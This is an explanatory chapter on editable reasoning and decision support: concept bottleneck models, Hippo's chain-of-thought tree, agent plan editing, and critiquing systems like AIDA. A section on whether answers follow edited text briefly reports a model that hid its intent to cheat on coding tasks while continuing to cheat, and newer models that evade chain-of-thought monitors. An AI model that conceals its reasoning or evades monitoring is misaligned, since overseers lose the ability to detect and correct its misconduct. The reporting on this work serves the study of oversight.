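A designer can make this kind of tuning easier to notice without forbidding legitimate changes. The planner could prompt for the weight before it shows any routes, and keep that first value on the screen. It could also show that North ranks first at any weight above 0.5, so that the pilot and anyone reviewing the flight can see how much the recommendation depends on the weight. For limits that no individual should be able to relax, such as the minimum fuel reserve, the airline can set a hard constraint and lock it.

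## Modifying the computer's intermediate steps before it answers

A pilot can correct a premise only if the planner takes it as an input, but some errors arise later, when the computer draws a wrong conclusion and builds on it. Suppose a program examines an accurate radar image, wrongly concludes that the gap between two storms is wide, and recommends flying through it. The pilot has no premise to replace and wants to correct the conclusion before the program recommends a route.

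The correction works only if the recommended route depends on that conclusion. If the program gets the route from the image some other way and merely displays the conclusion next to it, the pilot's correction won't change the route.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built this dependence into the program. A *concept bottleneck model* has two stages. The first maps the input, such as an x-ray, to a list of named concepts ("bone spur", "narrow joint space"). The second computes the answer from those concepts alone:

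concepts = *g*(input), answer = *f*(concepts)

The user can replace any concept, and the model then reruns *f*. Since *f* never receives the input itself, it cannot use the input to bypass the correction.

Suppose the storm program uses three concepts, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, and recommends the gap when this score is positive:

score = 2 × wide gap + 1 × weakening storms − 2 × lightning − 0.5

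| | Wide gap | Weakening storms | Lightning | Score | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program's reading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | Through the gap |
| Pilot adds lightning | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | Around |
| Pilot adds weakening storms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | Through the gap |
| Pilot adds both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Through the gap |

Adding lightning to the program's reading reverses the recommendation. But if the storms are also weakening, the same edit lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5 without changing the recommendation. An unchanged recommendation therefore doesn't prove that the program ignored the edit.

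Koh and colleagues tested bottleneck models on knee x-rays, where the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, and on photos of 200 bird species. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary neural network. On the bird photos, the bottleneck models were less accurate, with error rates of 20 to 24 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network.

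The researchers then simulated an expert's corrections by replacing the model's concept values with the recorded true ones. Correcting just two concepts per x-ray lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers called their bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never misidentified a feature.

One x-ray model performed slightly worse when researchers gave it the true concepts. They had trained it to put much more weight on getting the final grade right than on getting the concepts right, and its concepts matched the true ones less closely.

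### Leakage

A bottleneck model often represents a concept as a number between 0 and 1, which can also carry other information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines *leakage* as any information in these numbers beyond the probability that the concept is present.

Suppose turbulence matters for the storm decision, but the designer didn't include it as a concept. During training, the first stage might learn to output 0.9 for a wide gap in smooth air and 0.6 for a wide gap in turbulent air. The display reads "wide gap: yes" in both cases. The second stage might learn to use the difference:

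score = 5 × wide gap + 1 × weakening storms − 2 × lightning − 3.5

With no lightning or weakening, smooth air gives a score of 1.0 and turbulent air gives −0.5, so the program correctly avoids the turbulent gap. The pilot then measures the gap, finds that it is wide, and raises the 0.6 to 1. Entering this true value changes the score to 1.5, and the program wrongly recommends flying into turbulence.

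*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this danger and proposes a training method that limits each component to information about its own concept. In the storm example, that would remove the surprise but also the program's only information about turbulence. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that models need some leakage to be accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. On this view, corrections can still work if they don't overwrite the leaked information. Some models represent each concept with many numbers, so an edit can change the width of the gap without changing the turbulence information, as long as the model was trained to keep the two separate.

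### What people do with editable concepts

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, replaced the simulated expert with real users. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, and 104 lay participants played blackjack with a model's advice. Where editing was available, participants could change the concepts with sliders.

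Only 7 of the 12 clinicians and 23 of the 52 players who had sliders changed anything. Of their 336 changes, 43 (about one in eight) altered the model's recommendation. The concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve accuracy. Changing concepts often increased trust in the model, sometimes when that trust was unwarranted. The lay groups had only 13 people each, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

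Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a much larger test with 705 participants. In one study people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they distinguished two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, and the model classified eight of them correctly. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

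| Participants' accuracy | No help | Model's answer only | Answer and concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

The best groups were only about three percentage points more accurate than the model alone. People who could edit the concepts did almost no better than people who could only see them, and the difference was not significant in either study.

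People were more likely to edit concepts that the model had misread than those it had read correctly. With the sparrows, they changed 33 percent of the misread concepts and 5 percent of the others. With the emails, they changed 22 percent and 9 percent, respectively. But they left most of the misread concepts alone, and about 35 percent of the people who could edit never did.

Participants in the sparrow study who edited at least once were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for people who saw only the model's answer (*p* = 0.049). This comparison is weak because more careful people may also be more likely to edit. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the non-editors made no such difference in the email study, so motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But care may improve accuracy more with sparrows, because a careful person can see whether a chest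 is striped, while reasonable people may disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone".

### Hippo: a chain of thought as an editable tree

A designer has to choose the concepts for a bottleneck model in advance. A language model can write different intermediate steps in ordinary language for every question, but this *chain of thought* may run to many paragraphs. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that breaks the text into a tree of short nodes, which users can edit before they see the answer.

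For the question "Where should I travel to during the spring break?", Hippo works as follows:

1. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, writes a chain of thought.
2. A second language model, GPT-4o, divides it into topics and subtopics. A node about beach destinations might branch into popular beaches and quieter ones. Hippo displays one node at a time and completes each branch before starting the next.
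3. GPT-4o also flags passages that would benefit from the user's input, such as "what is the user's budget?" Hippo stops there and asks, and the user can answer or skip the question.
4. The user can pause at any time to edit a node, delete it or its whole branch, regenerate it, or add a new node with an instruction such as "consider places I can reach by train".
5. Hippo combines the edited nodes into a new chain of thought, places it after the original question and has the model write an answer.

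When the user points to a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights nodes with related meaning. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a match in meaning doesn't show that a node caused the sentence.

An early prototype of Hippo stopped at every node for the user to confirm the reasoning. This took too much attention, and users quickly lost patience with long chains. Many nodes in a travel answer would also be harmless generalities that give the user nothing to decide. The researchers therefore made Hippo stop only at nodes that need clarification and skip near-duplicates, because users became frustrated when they were asked about the Caribbean in two branches.

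With fewer stops, the user depends on GPT-4o to choose the right ones. It looks for uncertainty, preferences and personal experience, so a false statement that sounds confident could pass without a stop. Hippo also stopped unnecessarily when a neuroscientist used it to ask how the brain consolidates memories. It stopped at a node where the model had written that it was "a bit fuzzy" on a mechanism, but the neuroscientist wasn't confused about that point and didn't want to give input there.

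### What sixteen people reported about Hippo

Pang and colleagues compared Hippo with a version that also let users edit the chain of thought but showed it as plain text. This made the comparison fairer than one with an ordinary chatbot. Sixteen people used both versions on two dilemmas, one about a friend who takes advantage of their hospitality and one about parents who can no longer manage their money. They then rated each version from 1 to 7.

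| Rating | Editable text | Hippo | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control over the steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Future use | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
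| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

With nine ratings, a strict correction for multiple tests would leave only the first two differences significant.

These figures are all self-reported. The dilemmas had no correct answers, and the researchers did not score anyone's decision, so the study doesn't show whether Hippo improved decisions. The higher confidence is therefore hard to interpret. People may have understood their situation better, or they may only have become more comfortable with the model's view of it, which would be a danger.

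The control rating measures how much control participants felt they had. Participants could rewrite any part of the plain text, yet one said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Only four people added their own experiences or opinions to it. With Hippo, everyone answered questions and regenerated or added content, but people rarely made edits unless prompted. The questions may have contributed more to the sense of control than the edit buttons did, although the study can't separate their effects. One participant disliked the questions, saying that having to confirm so much made the model seem less capable.

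### Editing an agent's plan

Experimenters can score plans more easily than advice about a friend, because they can check whether the right actions follow. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied people supervising an *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. The agent first wrote a plan with numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as setting an alarm.

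The researchers assigned 248 people to four groups. One group could edit the plan, one could supervise the actions, one could do both, and one could do neither. Editing meant adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Supervising meant approving each action, giving feedback or specifying a different action. Everyone worked on the same six simulated tasks, three with correct plans and three with flawed ones.

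| Tasks completed correctly | Neither | Edit the plan | Supervise the actions | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |
| Two currency transactions (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Changing a weekday alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

The average differences were not significant, but editing helped in some cases and hurt in others. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions in one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. Splitting the step would have fixed this, but editing raised the success rate only to 10 or 13 percent. Participants had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, but most evidently didn't apply it to a plan that otherwise looked sensible.

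In the alarm task, the plan needed no fixes, and editors often made it worse. The plan determined what the agent did, so their mistakes took effect as reliably as corrections would have. Across all six tasks, editing lowered average plan quality from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. It also made the work more mentally demanding.

Being involved didn't help people learn when to trust the agent either. Among the people who could not edit, 79 to 97 percent trusted each flawed plan. In all four groups, people's trust matched the quality of the plan only about half the time.

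The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now far behind the best models. Better models should write fewer flawed plans, so editing could do more harm than good unless users also get better at recognizing which plans need it. Overrides did more harm than good in the joint-accuracy example with the more accurate computer.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a similar interface, in which the agent proposes a plan and the user can edit it before accepting it. Its designers hypothesize that this lets people contribute their knowledge of the task, and their planning in areas where they plan better than the agent. They also expect that people who have seen the plan can monitor its execution less closely. The Japan trip casts doubt on that last idea. The plan was correct, but the agent usually still failed by choosing an itinerary that did not match the request, and supervising its actions helped where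 editing the plan did not.

### Whether the answer follows the edited text

The main objection to editing a chain of thought is that the text may not determine the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it represents the process that led to the answer. In an unfaithful one, a model might cite safety as the reason for a route it actually recommended because similar routes were common in its training data. A user who rewrote the safety argument would then get the same route, perhaps with a new justification.

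Hippo gives the model the original question along with the edited chain, with no bottleneck to prevent the model from regenerating what the user deleted. Koh and colleagues warned about the same problem in concept models that also have a direct path from the input to the answer. A user can't cleanly change one concept in such a model, because the direct path may also encode that concept.

An edit can also change the answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a pilot changes "the storm is drifting north" to "the storm is drifting south", and the model switches from the southern route to the northern one. The model may have used the new direction, or it may have treated the edit as a sign that the pilot disliked its first answer. The pilot sees the same result in both cases, but in the second, an irrelevant edit would also have produced the northern route.

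Pang and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues (2025) on math and coding problems, which found that chains of thought may not faithfully represent a model's reasoning. They also say they did not systematically analyze how the model behaved after users' edits. One participant told Hippo that their friend tended to gaslight people, and was excited when the answer explained what to do if that happened. The edit clearly changed the text of the answer, but it is less clear whether it changed the main advice, which might have been to confront the friend either way.

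OpenAI researchers penalized a model during training for writing down its intentions to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intentions but continued to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*. The researchers changed the model's training rather than editing one answer, but the result shows that a model's visible reasoning can look cleaner without its behavior changing.

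More recent evidence concerns *monitorability*, or how well an observer can detect misbehavior from a model's chain of thought and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling its chain of thought. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, mostly in tests that instructed it to try. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a later OpenAI finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this monitoring in some tests.

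The tests also measured how often the models followed instructions to change their written reasoning. For reasoning of about 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra did so in 60.9 percent of cases and Sol in 16.1 percent, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. A model that can change its written reasoning on request may still reach its answer the same way, so this ability may not let users direct how the model reaches its answer. OpenAI considers the ability undesirable because it makes the written reasoning less reliable for monitors.

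None of these results measures whether a user's edit changes Astra's answer. A chain of thought could omit a real reason for the model's answer and still contain a calculation that the answer depends on. It could also be completely accurate about a decision the model would have reached without writing anything. Monitorability and the effectiveness of edits therefore need separate tests.

Users may also have less text to edit in the future. Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI study that found newer models increasingly solve difficult tasks without writing out detailed steps. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped" Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people can't read the reasoning at all.

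### Testing an edit by its effects

A defender of editable reasoning can reply that users can direct the answer without a complete account of how the model works, as long as the edited step affects the answer in the right way. An experimenter can test for that effect without seeing inside the model.

Suppose a pilot asks a model to choose between a northern and a southern route, without saying which way a storm is moving. The model writes that the storm is probably drifting north and recommends the southern route. The experimenter prepares several versions of the statement about the storm's direction and leaves the rest of the reasoning unchanged. The model then finishes the answer 20 times from each version, because a language model can give different answers to the same text.

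The invented counts below show how often three different models might recommend the southern route.

| Version of the step | Model that uses the step | Model that ignores it | Model that reacts to any edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Same meaning in other words | 18 | 17 | 7 |
| "Drifting north faster than expected" | 19 | 18 | 6 |
| "Drifting south" | 3 | 17 | 5 |

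Only the first model gives the pilot effective control. An experimenter who tried only the last version would have mistaken the third model for the first, since both usually switch to the northern route. The rewording and the faster northward drift distinguish the two models, because neither change should make the northern route more attractive.

The second model may have another good reason to prefer the southern route, just as weakening storms outweighed lightning in the concept example. To check, the experimenter can put "the storm is drifting south" in the question itself. If the model chooses the northern route but ignores the same fact when it appears in the chain of thought, the edit box is the problem. If it recommends the southern route in both cases, drift was probably not decisive, and the experimenter should test a different step.

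Failing this test is more informative than passing it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) finds the same asymmetry in bottleneck models, where poor results after corrections always indicate leakage, but good results don't rule it out. A language model might likewise use the storm's direction as the pilot intended and still base part of its answer on something it never wrote down. The test's results also apply only to similar questions and to the model tested, so designers would have to repeat the test whenever they replace the model.

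An interface could run a small version of this test during use. After the pilot edits a step, the interface could generate several answers with and without the edit and report, for example, that the southern route came up in nine of ten runs without the edit and two of ten with it. This would take more time and computing, so it makes most sense for steps the pilot considers decisive. If an important edit has no effect, the pilot can restate it in the question. For a safety limit such as 40 miles of clearance, a hard constraint in a separate planning program would be more dependable than any edit to the text.

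## Evaluating the user's decision: critiques and advice that come after it

When a user edits a language model's reasoning, the computer still produces the answer. An interface can instead let the user decide first and have the computer respond. In the 1994 experiment, the pilots who received a finished route judged it after it had already influenced what they looked at. A pilot who draws a route first at least has an independent idea to compare with the computer's. How much that helps depends on what the computer then displays.

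### Three responses to the same decision

Suppose a pilot has drawn a route north around a storm. The computer could respond in three ways.

| Design | What the computer might display | What the program needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critique | "This route uses 20 minutes of the fuel reserve." | A way to recognize particular faults |
| Evidence for and against | "For: a tailwind. Against: the storm is drifting north." | Facts that bear on any route the pilot proposes |
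| Delayed recommendation | A complete southern route | A way to find a good route by itself |

If the pilot had drawn a different route, the critique and the evidence would have changed, because both concern the pilot's proposal. The delayed recommendation would still have been the same southern route, because the computer calculated it independently of the pilot's route.

When a critiquing program finds no fault with a route, it displays nothing, and the pilot may take this as approval even if the program never checked for the fault that matters. A display of evidence, by contrast, lists points for and against a route whether it is good or bad. This takes longer to read but gives the pilot something to compare with other routes.

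### How critiquing programs work

A *critiquing system*, or *critic*, takes as input a description of the problem and the user's partial or finished solution. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, dates the term to 1986 and distinguishes critics from expert systems by their use of the user's solution. An expert system needs a clearly specified problem and returns a complete solution. The user then has to accept or reject a solution that they did not help work out and may not fully understand. A critic leaves the solution to the user and can be useful with only partial knowledge of the field.

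How much knowledge a critic needs depends on how it evaluates the user's solution. A *differential* critic works out its own solution and comments on the differences. An *analytical* critic examines the user's solution directly, for example by testing it against rules. In flight planning, a differential critic that generates a poor route may fault the user's good route for being different. An analytical critic that only calculates fuel doesn't need to generate a route, but it will miss every problem unrelated to fuel.

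The timing of a critique also matters. An active critic comments as soon as it detects a problem, while a passive one comments only when the user asks. In design software, people often consulted a passive critic only when they thought they had finished, by which time the faults took a great deal of work to repair. Active critics avoid this delay, but they interrupt people, as interruptive warnings do.

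### Identifying antibodies with AIDA

One of the few experiments on critiquing tested AIDA, the Antibody Identification Assistant, a program for blood banks. Before a transfusion, medical technologists must check whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. They mix the patient's serum with several samples of red cells whose antigens (the surface molecules that antibodies bind to) are known, and record which samples react.

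The invented panel below covers three antigens, called E, K and S. Real panels have more antigens and more cells.

| Test cell | Has E | Has K | Has S | Reacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The technologist first rules out antibodies. Cell 2 has K and cell 3 has S, and neither reacted, so the patient probably has no antibody against K or S. An antibody against E (anti-E) remains, and it fits the results because the two cells with E reacted and the two without it did not.

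Four cells are too few to be conclusive. There are six ways to choose which two of the four cells react, so an antigen carried by two of them would match the results by chance one time in six. With three reacting and three non-reacting cells, there are 20 ways, and the probability of a chance match falls to 5 percent.

AIDA left this work to the technologist and monitored it for four kinds of problem. The examples refer to the invented panel.

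| What AIDA monitored | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Errors of commission and omission | Ruling out E because cell 3 did not react, although cell 3 has no E (commission), or leaving S open although cell 3 rules it out (omission) |
| An incomplete protocol | Answering "anti-E" without testing whether the patient's own red cells carry E, which would make that antibody unlikely |
| An answer inconsistent with the data | Answering "anti-S", although cell 4 reacted without having S |
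| An answer inconsistent with prior probabilities | Naming a very rare antibody when a common one fits the same reactions |

These checks overlap, so the program has more than one chance to catch a mistake. Suppose a technologist wrongly rules out E and the first check misses it. Any other single answer on this panel will conflict with the reactions, so the third check can still catch the error. If the first check misses 30 percent of such mistakes and the third misses 20 percent, both will miss only 6 percent if their failures are independent. The failures would not be independent if both checks used the same faulty rule about what a reaction means.

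Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who used the critic with a group that had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (*p* < 0.000005). According to the researchers' 1999 report, those who used the critic made no misdiagnoses in three of the cases.

So large a difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the group was small, so the true error rate may not be zero. If 20 people solve a case without an error, for instance, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. And because the comparison group had no help, the result shows only that a good critic is better than nothing, not that it is better than a program that proposes an answer.

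### When the critic is wrong

The researchers' pilot study comes closer to that second comparison. In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (published online in 2020, though the study dates from the 1990s), Guerlain, Smith and colleagues gave 32 certified technologists one of two kinds of help. One version automatically completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. The other monitored technologists and critiqued them as they did the analysis themselves.

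The automatic version led to 29 percent more errors than the critiquing version. It introduced new errors where its knowledge was inadequate, while the critiquing version did not. Since this was a pilot study with 32 people, the exact percentage deserves little weight, but the direction of the difference fits the flight study, where some pilots accepted a poor route they had asked the computer for.

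This can happen when an antibody is weak. Cells can carry a single or double dose of some antigens, and a weak antibody may fail to react with a single dose. Cell 3 could therefore carry S and show no reaction even though the patient has anti-S. A program that applies a simple rule would then rule out anti-S. A technologist who asked the program to do that step might never look at cell 3. One who works through the panel by hand has looked at the cell and knows how strongly the others reacted before the program comments.

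The critic can be wrong about the same case in two ways. If the technologist crosses S off the list, the critic reports nothing, and the technologist is no worse off than without it. If the technologist leaves S open because the reactions look weak, the critic may report an error of omission. The second failure is more dangerous because it puts pressure on a technologist who reasoned correctly.

The system's knowledge did not fully cover the fourth case in the AIDA experiment, and misdiagnoses still occurred there. A critic's rules therefore remain brittle, but when they fail, the technologist also has their own analysis to rely on.

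The joint-accuracy formula for recommendations doesn't apply here, but a similar one does. Let the user's first answer be right with probability *u*. The critic flags wrong answers at rate *d* and right answers at rate *f*. A user whose wrong answer is flagged corrects it with probability *s*, and a user whose right answer is flagged abandons it with probability *g*. Then

joint accuracy = *u*(1 − *fg*) + (1 − *u*)*ds*

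The first term is the share of right answers that remain after the critique, and the second is the share of wrong answers that the critic helps to correct. The table uses invented numbers, with *u* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.75 throughout.

| Situation | *d* | *f* | *g* | Joint accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The critic's knowledge is good | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.866 |
| The critic flags nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0.700 |
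| It is often wrong, and users mostly keep right answers | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.703 |
| It is often wrong, and users mostly give way | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.577 |

In the second and third rows, a critic that fails leaves people about as well off as they were before. In the last row it does harm, because users treat its comments as corrections. Critiquing therefore protects users from the critic's brittleness only if they are prepared to disagree with it.

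The formula also assumes that *u* stays the same when people have a critic. If technologists work less carefully because they expect AIDA to catch their mistakes, *u* will fall. A short experiment might not detect this, since people may need months of good experience with a program before they relax.

### Miller's case for Evaluative AI

A critic comments on faults in one answer, whereas *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (Miller, 2023) proposes a program that gives evidence for and against each answer the user is considering. Miller calls this *Evaluative AI* and illustrates it by contrasting two friends. Bluster always says what the right decision is and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you propose, gives you the points for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise.

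The argument starts from the premise that people find it hard to judge when to trust a recommendation. They ignore good ones or follow bad ones, and in both cases tend to fixate on one hypothesis without seriously considering others.

Its second premise is that explaining the recommendation often doesn't solve this problem. Miller cites experiments in which people gave explanations little attention, or became overconfident after reading explanations with no useful information. In his group's study of expert board-game players, most did not really engage with either the recommendations or the explanations. He acknowledges that some experiments have found a benefit from explanations.

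The third premise is that a program that justifies its own answer controls which option is discussed. A user who prefers another option can sometimes ask why the program rejected it, but the display will give only reasons against it.

Miller bases the last premise, about how people think, on *abductive reasoning*, in which a person notices something that needs explaining, forms hypotheses about its cause, judges how plausible they are, and settles on one until new evidence appears. A physician who starts from a patient's symptoms compares possible diseases. But if a program gives a diagnosis, the physician also has to work out how the program reached it. Miller concludes that the program should instead directly help the physician explain the patient's illness.

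Such evidence can be numerical. Suppose a physician suspects pneumonia in a patient with a fever and a clear chest x-ray. In an invented set of records, fever occurs in 80 percent of patients with pneumonia and 40 percent of patients without it, so fever doubles the odds of pneumonia. A clear x-ray occurs in 10 percent of patients with pneumonia and 80 percent of those without it, so it divides the odds by eight. If the odds started even and the two findings are independent within each group, the odds are now one to four, a probability of 20 percent. The physician can see that the x-ray outweighs the fever, and can discount the x-ray if the image is poor.

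However, if the program ranks ten diseases by such a total, it effectively recommends the top one. A designer could avoid this by showing evidence only for the diseases that the physician enters, but then the program cannot reveal one that the physician forgot. Miller allows the program to help narrow the options to a manageable set, so he does not require people to think of every possibility themselves.

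The proposal applies only to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. This excludes many uses of decision support. For example, a pilot choosing a diversion airport may be accountable but not have time to explore.

There is good evidence, including the pilots' recorded reasoning, for the premise that recommendations can mislead people. The premise that people reason better when a program follows their own process is harder to establish, because the process Miller describes comes largely from studies of experts, who can often think of a few plausible hypotheses quickly. If a beginner's first hypotheses were all wrong, the program would give accurate evidence about diseases the patient doesn't have.

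Miller also reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster to Prudence, but the question was about two imaginary friends, and the audience had no decision to make.

### Forward reasoning and what has tested it

An earlier paper, *Forward Reasoning Decision Support* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021), made a related argument based on the distinction between forward and backward reasoning that Zhang later tested with pilots. A user who reasons backward has to reconstruct the decision, so the program and the user each make it separately, with little benefit from working together. In forward designs, the program helps the user at each step.

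Zhang and colleagues set out three conditions for a design that copes with uncertain output:

- *Detectability*: users can notice the program's errors with reasonable effort.
- *Correctability*: they can fix those errors with reasonable effort.
- *Non-criticality*: an unnoticed error does not stop them from finishing the task or cause severe harm.

Explanations address only the first condition. In the 1994 flight study, the poor eastern route met only the second condition, because pilots could easily sketch another route but no display showed the danger.

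The 2021 paper illustrates forward designs with existing tools. One tool suggests changes while a person cleans up a table of data, and the person can edit a suggestion that is nearly right or ignore a useless one. Another lets people edit part of a machine translation, then retranslates the affected text. Errors in these tools do little harm because the user is already looking at where they appear. The paper did not test the idea on high-stakes decisions, where users may notice an error much later.

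In Zhang's 2024 experiment with diversion aids, hints encouraged forward reasoning, but less so once an emergency began. An interface may therefore have less influence on the direction of reasoning when the decision has to be made.

Cassandra, the operating-room aid from 2025, is closer to Miller's proposal because it responded to the team's own diagnosis. But it also ranked alternatives, which made it partly a recommender. The study also could not compare the accuracy of the two groups. Neither experiment establishes that giving users evidence for and against an option produces more accurate decisions than giving them a recommendation.

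### Holding back the recommendation

A designer whose program already recommends answers can make a smaller change by withholding each recommendation until the user has given an answer. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept the computer's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such features in 2021: having users answer before seeing the recommendation, making them wait for it, and making them request it.

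According to Miller's summary, cognitive forcing slightly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, mainly because people rejected more of the wrong recommendations. It did not significantly improve their overall performance. Participants also liked these designs least, which Buçinca and colleagues attributed to people's reluctance to exert mental effort. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*.

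Overreliance can fall without performance improving if users also accept fewer right answers. In the first example for the recommendations formula, lowering the acceptance of wrong answers from 70 to 60 percent raises joint accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, but a fall in the acceptance of right answers from 90 to about 86 percent would cancel that gain. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

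The finding about need for cognition raises a question of fairness, because the people who gain least may be those already inclined to accept the recommendation without much thought. Even if decisions improve on average, these users could remain almost as likely as before to accept a bad recommendation, while spending the same time and effort as everyone else.

Miller is cautious about forcing people to think slowly and deliberately, because an expert's quick intuition can be better. He cites a study of gastroenterology diagnoses in which intuition outperformed testing hypotheses step by step. However, a user's first answer can still be quick. Asking a specialist for an immediate impression would preserve the intuition, but asking for a written justification might replace it with whatever is easiest to put into words.

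### Sleep scoring: help from the start or a later check

A delay that tries a participant's patience in the laboratory also uses up working hours in a clinic. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) examines both accuracy and time in a study of eight professionals who mark *arousals*, brief disruptions of sleep that appear in recordings of brain activity. Physicians use the number of arousals to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnea, but experts often disagree about which events to mark.

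Each participant scored about 12 hours of recordings, some manually and some with help from a program that identifies likely arousals. The help came either from the start or as a quality check after they had finished their own scoring. One version of the program only marked events, while the other also showed the basis for each mark, such as the signals that had contributed most.

The quality check is a delayed recommendation by the definition above, because the program finds arousals without using the scorer's marks. The scorer can still use it like a critique by looking at where the two sets of marks differ.

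The program's threshold suits this use. The researchers chose it with a measure called F2, which treats missed events as more serious than false ones:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the program's marks that are right, and recall is the share of real arousals that it marks. A program with 60 percent precision and 90 percent recall scores 0.82, while one with those figures reversed scores only 0.64. Users of the first program can expect more false marks to reject but fewer missed arousals to find themselves.

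The professionals scored significantly more accurately with the program's help than without it, and their results varied less from person to person. When used as a quality check after scoring, the version that showed its reasons improved the accuracy of individual marks by a median of about 30 percent over help without reasons. Checking afterwards also led to better total counts. But both the check and the extra information took more time. Help from the start was faster, and most participants preferred it.

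The improvement over unaided scoring needs careful interpretation because Kraft and colleagues measured it against the same clinical standard they had used to train the program. If that standard has a consistent bias, the program will have learned it, and a scorer who copies the program will appear more accurate. The researchers also compared the results with a consensus of several scorers, a useful second standard because experts disagree so often.

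Counts can also improve without the individual marks becoming more accurate. A scorer who misses ten arousals and marks ten that aren't there still gets the correct total. This may do no harm if the physician uses only the total, but it would matter if the timing of an event helps to identify its cause.

The preferences of eight participants are only a rough guide to what other clinics would choose. Seven were willing to use the system with at most minor changes, so the extra time evidently did not deter them. A clinic could reserve the later check for difficult recordings, or for those where a counting error would change the treatment.

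### The costs of deciding first

Added time is the easiest of these drawbacks to weigh. If a check adds two minutes to each of 100 cases and prevents three errors, it takes about 67 minutes to prevent each error. A hospital would accept that to avoid a dangerous transfusion, but it might not to avoid a mistake in a routine calendar entry. Miller's restriction to infrequent decisions is partly a response to this.

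Irritation depends on the share of flags that are false as well as on the number of extra steps. Suppose a critic flags 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. For a user who is right 70 percent of the time, about 23 percent of the flags are false. For an expert who is right 97 percent of the time, about 80 percent of the same critic's flags are false. The expert has good reason to find it annoying and may begin to dismiss its comments unread, including the few that would have prevented an error. A critic for experts therefore needs to flag a much smaller share of right answers than one for beginners.

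Irandoust notes that people may accept criticism from a computer more easily than from a colleague, because no one else sees it. That advantage would probably disappear if the employer kept a record of every critique.

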